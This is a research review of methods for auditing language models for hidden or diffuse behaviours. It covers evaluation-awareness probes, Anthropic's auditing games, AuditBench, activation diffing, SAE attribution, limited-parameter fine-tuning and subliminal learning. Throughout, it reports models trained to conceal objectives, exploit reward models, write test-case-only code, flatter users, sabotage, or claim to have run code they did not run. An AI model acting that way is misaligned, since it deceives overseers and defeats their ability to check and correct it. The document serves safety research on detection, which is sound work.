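Probes have found information about this distinction in many models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported in 2025 that a simple linear probe generalized well to new data. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) averaged the probe's score over each prompt, which suits a cue with no particular location. According to Devbunova, it found that the signal grew predictably with size in models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed 35 models, and the best probe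 reached an AUC of 0.86. In the median model, the most informative layer was 46% of the way through the network. A middle layer can therefore represent evidence from across a prompt along a single direction.

A model's own words are a poor substitute for a probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* studied six open models, and in each one a probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, a judge found no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The correlation between the judge's scores and the probe's never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly with the judge's scores. Pushing the activations towards the "test" end of the probe's direction nevertheless made several models mention tests more.

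Devbunova rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions and showed that some probes respond to a prompt's layout rather than its purpose. In another experiment, she gave the messages a formal, academic tone but kept their layout, and the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests. With both the formal tone and the benchmark layout, it classified 88% to 91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. Register, the most obviously diffuse of these cues, therefore didn't make this probe more likely to classify a message as a test. Her probe also classified none of the requests in two collections of harmful prompts as tests. She notes that the 2025 probes, in contrast, consistently flagged safety benchmarks, so different probes evidently respond to different cues.

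Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium to classify 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and used integrated gradients to find which tokens mattered. The 5% of tokens with the highest scores supplied about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary describe the larger model's attribution as diffused across the entire prompt.

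The top 5% of tokens supplied 45% of the signal, nine times what they would have supplied if it were spread evenly. The prompts may have favoured localized cues, because the researchers built them around artificial names and task formatting. The models were also told to classify the prompt, so the scores do not show which tokens would change their behaviour in an ordinary conversation.

The same study compared two ways to change the models' classification from "Evaluation" to "Deployment". Editing the prompt worked for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. Steering the activations worked for 23.5% with Mini and 41.0% with Medium. These results are consistent with the larger model using evidence that is more diffuse in the prompt but more compact inside the model. However, the edits also added wording typical of real use, so they did more than remove signs of a test.

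### Finding a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, investigators try to find a behaviour that other researchers deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which the planted objective was to produce whatever reward models score highly. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit why it behaved this way.

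Four teams investigated without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. On the fastest team, one researcher found the objective in 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features it activated, and found one that led to the documents about reward models.

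The SAE may not have been necessary for this, because searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence found the documents equally well. Anthropic gives a better example of what SAEs can add, in which an auditor notices chocolate in a model's omelette recipe. Searching the training data with that recipe finds only other recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model writes it are about reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

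This is encouraging for feature methods, because the cause was not in the recipe. But the game did not test diffuse expression. Chocolate in an omelette is conspicuous, and a small set of documents stated the objective explicitly, which probably helped give it recognizable features. A slight bias that the model learned from thousands of examples that never mentioned it might have no such features.

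In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time when it worked alone, and it often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may be too high.

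A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which is some evidence that weakly expressed behaviours are hard to detect even when the auditor knows what to look for.

Overt behaviour is easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

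### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single game is weak evidence of which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Every combination of behaviour and training methods gave 56 models.

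The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. The researchers tested 13 configurations, one with only chat and 12 that each added a different tool. In each run, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The table shows results for six configurations, averaged over all 56 models with 16 runs each.

| Tools | Success rate |
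|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are *black-box* tools, which do not look inside the model. One has the model continue raw text, another has it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third has it continue an answer that the auditor has begun. In each case, a second model generates up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Without the generated prompts, the three techniques did no better than chat.

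The gains came mostly from models trained on documents. With text completion and generated prompts, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool outperformed chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs provided little benefit on any group overall, though they helped in individual cases. For one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAE features raised that to 8. Three other tools each revealed it in 14 or 15.

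Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool returns relevant evidence but does not raise the agent's success rate. One planted behaviour was writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In other cases, the agents used a good tool too rarely or followed false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

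The SAE tool could also miss diffuse cues. To reduce noise, the researchers used a language model to discard features it judged low-level or syntactic, then kept only the tokens whose remaining features shared a theme. This may be sensible when the hidden behaviour concerns a topic such as regulation, but if it concerns style, the filter could discard the evidence, since contractions, sentence openings and punctuation are all low-level features. The tool also used a fixed set of 50 prompts, so it could not show a change that develops over a long conversation.

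### Are diffuse behaviours harder to find?

No one appears to have measured whether audits miss diffuse behaviours more often than narrow ones. Sheshadri and colleagues report results for each behaviour but do not classify the behaviours as diffuse or narrow. Some of the individual results are still informative.

In their blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues note that flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appear in nearly every response, and that the agent reliably finds them through ordinary conversation. Being widespread therefore does not by itself hide a behaviour. Conversation often failed to reveal behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. One of these, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, depends on a localized cue, the user's statement of where they work.

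The subtle preference for Russia's interests comes closest to a slight bias across many answers, and chatting with the model often failed to reveal it. But the preference appears only in policy discussions, so chatting may have failed because the context is narrow rather than because the preference is subtle.

Another planted behaviour is a tone that becomes much more enthusiastic over a conversation. Summaries of the Petri transcripts described this change directly, but the agents mistook the diffuse cue for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. A person might mislabel a broad SAE feature in the same way.

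These behaviours differ in topic, frequency and strength as well as diffuseness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of diffuseness. A better experiment would plant the same blatant behaviour in two models, triggered by a single word in one and by a register in the other, with both triggers equally common in the auditor's prompts. In a second pair, one model could express a bias strongly in a few answers, while the other expresses the same bias slightly in many.

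### Comparing activations before and after training

Some newer methods do not require the auditor to guess what triggers a behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations:

dⱼ = average over texts of (activation at token j after fine-tuning − activation at token j before)

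They did this for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. To interpret the result, they inserted it into another prompt to see which words the model predicted, and steered the fine-tuned model with it to see what that model wrote. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, asking each at most five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, with 50 questions.

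As with span-level SAEs, averaging favours whatever stays constant. If fine-tuning changed the activations only on texts that read like a beginner's, and 1% of the web texts did, the average would contain just 1% of the change. The method succeeds because fine-tuning on a narrow subject also shifts the activations on unrelated texts.

Minder and colleagues attribute this constant shift to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the activations along the shifted direction with those of the original model, the fine-tuned model predicted its training data less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted unrelated text better.

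Mixing one unrelated document into the training data for every ten about the planted subject weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agents did poorly in every setting. Some models also learned the planted facts less well from the mixed data, which may explain part of the weakening. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

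Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models are unusually easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues say their own models may likewise be easier to audit than ones "where concerning behaviors emerge more diffusely". "Diffusely" here describes how training changes the model, not how a cue is spread over a text. An objective that emerged from months of varied training might leave only a weak trace, even if a single word triggered it.

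AuditBench may offer an example. Its conversation-trained models, which learned from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, were harder to audit than its document-trained models, which learned from 40,000 documents about one behaviour. The ordinary conversations may have hidden the traces, but another possible reason is that demonstrations never state the behaviour in words. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar difference when it compared weights instead of activations. Keeping only the largest component of the change in the weights made document-trained models much easier to audit, but barely helped with conversation-trained ones.

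### Attribution to features instead of words

Attribution and SAEs can also work together. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) score SAE features by how much they contribute to a behaviour. They begin with a prompt that sometimes leads to the behaviour and sometimes does not, and collect an answer of each kind. For feature i at token t of the prompt, the score for one answer is

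δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, aₜ is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ is the gradient of the answer's log-loss (the loss is high when the answer is improbable). The formula is gradient times input, with the average activation as the baseline. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and makes the answer more likely.

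They then subtract the score for the answer without the behaviour. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same activations, so only the gradients differ:

difference = −((gₜ − g′ₜ) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

where g′ₜ is the gradient for the answer without the behaviour. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and the two gradients along its direction are −0.02 and 0.01. The difference is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 in favour of the behaviour.

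Finally, they average over the tokens of the prompt and over many prompts. Averaging over tokens suits a diffuse condition, because a register feature that contributes 0.02 at each of 200 tokens gets the same average as a word feature that contributes 4.0 at one of them. Averaging over prompts works because an SAE feature has the same meaning in every prompt. A saliency map cannot be averaged this way, since the third word of one prompt has nothing to do with the third word of another.

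Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. The same feature ranked first for both models. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it makes a model's writing provocative and aggressive. In models without these problems, steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, more than any other candidate. The feature seems to represent a tone as much as a subject, so a tone that runs through whole answers can have a compact representation inside a model.

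The method doesn't require guessing the trigger, but someone must be able to tell whether an answer shows the behaviour. This is easy for bad medical advice but impossible for a single recommendation of a cloud provider. The method can also miss a change because of its baseline. If the average activation ā comes from the audited model and training has shifted all the model's activations by the same amount, the shift appears in both aₜ and ā and cancels out. Comparing the model with its earlier version would reveal this shift.

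### How easily a model learns the behaviour

*Limited-parameter fine-tuning* tests for a hidden behaviour by training the model to show it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. They train a random fraction p of the adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and compute

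R = behaviour score after training fraction p ÷ behaviour score after training all of them

R is compared with its value for similar models, or for behaviours the model is not thought to have. The useful range was roughly 3% to 25% of parameters, because training too few teaches the model nothing, while training all of them can teach the behaviour to any model.

In the first test, five models misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their responses. Ten standard attempts to make the models reveal this behaviour could not distinguish these five from harmless models. After training on 5% of the parameters, each of the five scored higher for its hidden behaviour than its harmless counterpart.

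The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had chosen these seven because they showed their behaviour clearly. The training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

Two tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of its parameters made it show distress openly, while two other models needed a larger share trained. Gemma's trigger is at least partly diffuse because it develops over several turns,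 and the method worked without reproducing it.

A hidden objective would be harder to detect if it were expressed diffusely. To use the method, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and write blatant examples of it, so a bias towards a cloud provider can be checked for only after someone has thought of that bias. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

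### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Three teams won the auditing game by reading or searching the training data, but this approach can fail completely in *subliminal learning*, where a model acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on these sequences then preferred owls too. The same procedure can transfer harmful behaviour.

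Liu and colleagues measure the evidence in a response r to a prompt q with a *preference gap*:

gap = log P(r | owl instruction, q) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, q)

The gap is positive if the owl instruction makes those numbers more likely. Individual responses may have a gap of either sign, but the expected gap for text that the teacher wrote under the owl instruction cannot be negative, because it is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ.

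A small average effect can build up over a large training set. Suppose each sequence pushes the student model 0.1 units towards preferring owls on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single sequence then provides almost no evidence of the effect, but ten thousand independent sequences push the model 1,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of 100.

The experiments fit this account. Across two models and two traits, the correlation between a response's gap and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total change was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase comes from averaging within groups, which removes noise, rather than from accumulation during training.

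The signal is partly localized. Liu and colleagues cite a follow-up study that traced it to *divergence tokens*, a small share of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. An attribution method could in principle highlight those tokens, but an auditor who saw a highlighted 7 in a list of numbers would have no reason to connect it with owls. Calculating the preference gap wouldn't help the auditor find the trait either, because the calculation requires the owl instruction.

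The trait may be much easier to detect inside the student. One of Minder and colleagues' test models had learned from number sequences to prefer cats. Their agent identified the preference from the activation differences alone, and "cat" was among the words the differences produced. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) examined a similar preference for cats by training students to match only some of a teacher's activation values, chosen at random. With 500 or more values, the students' preference was nearly as strong as the teacher's, and it largely disappeared only when they matched a single value. The paper calls the signal "broadly distributed but low-dimensional", meaning that many individual values carry it but it varies in only a few ways.

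It is uncertain how often this happens outside experiments. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is typically absent when training can change all of a model's weights, but can be strong under low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that restricts how the weights can change. Liu and colleagues trained their students with low-rank adaptation, so their results may overstate the risk for developers who train all the weights.
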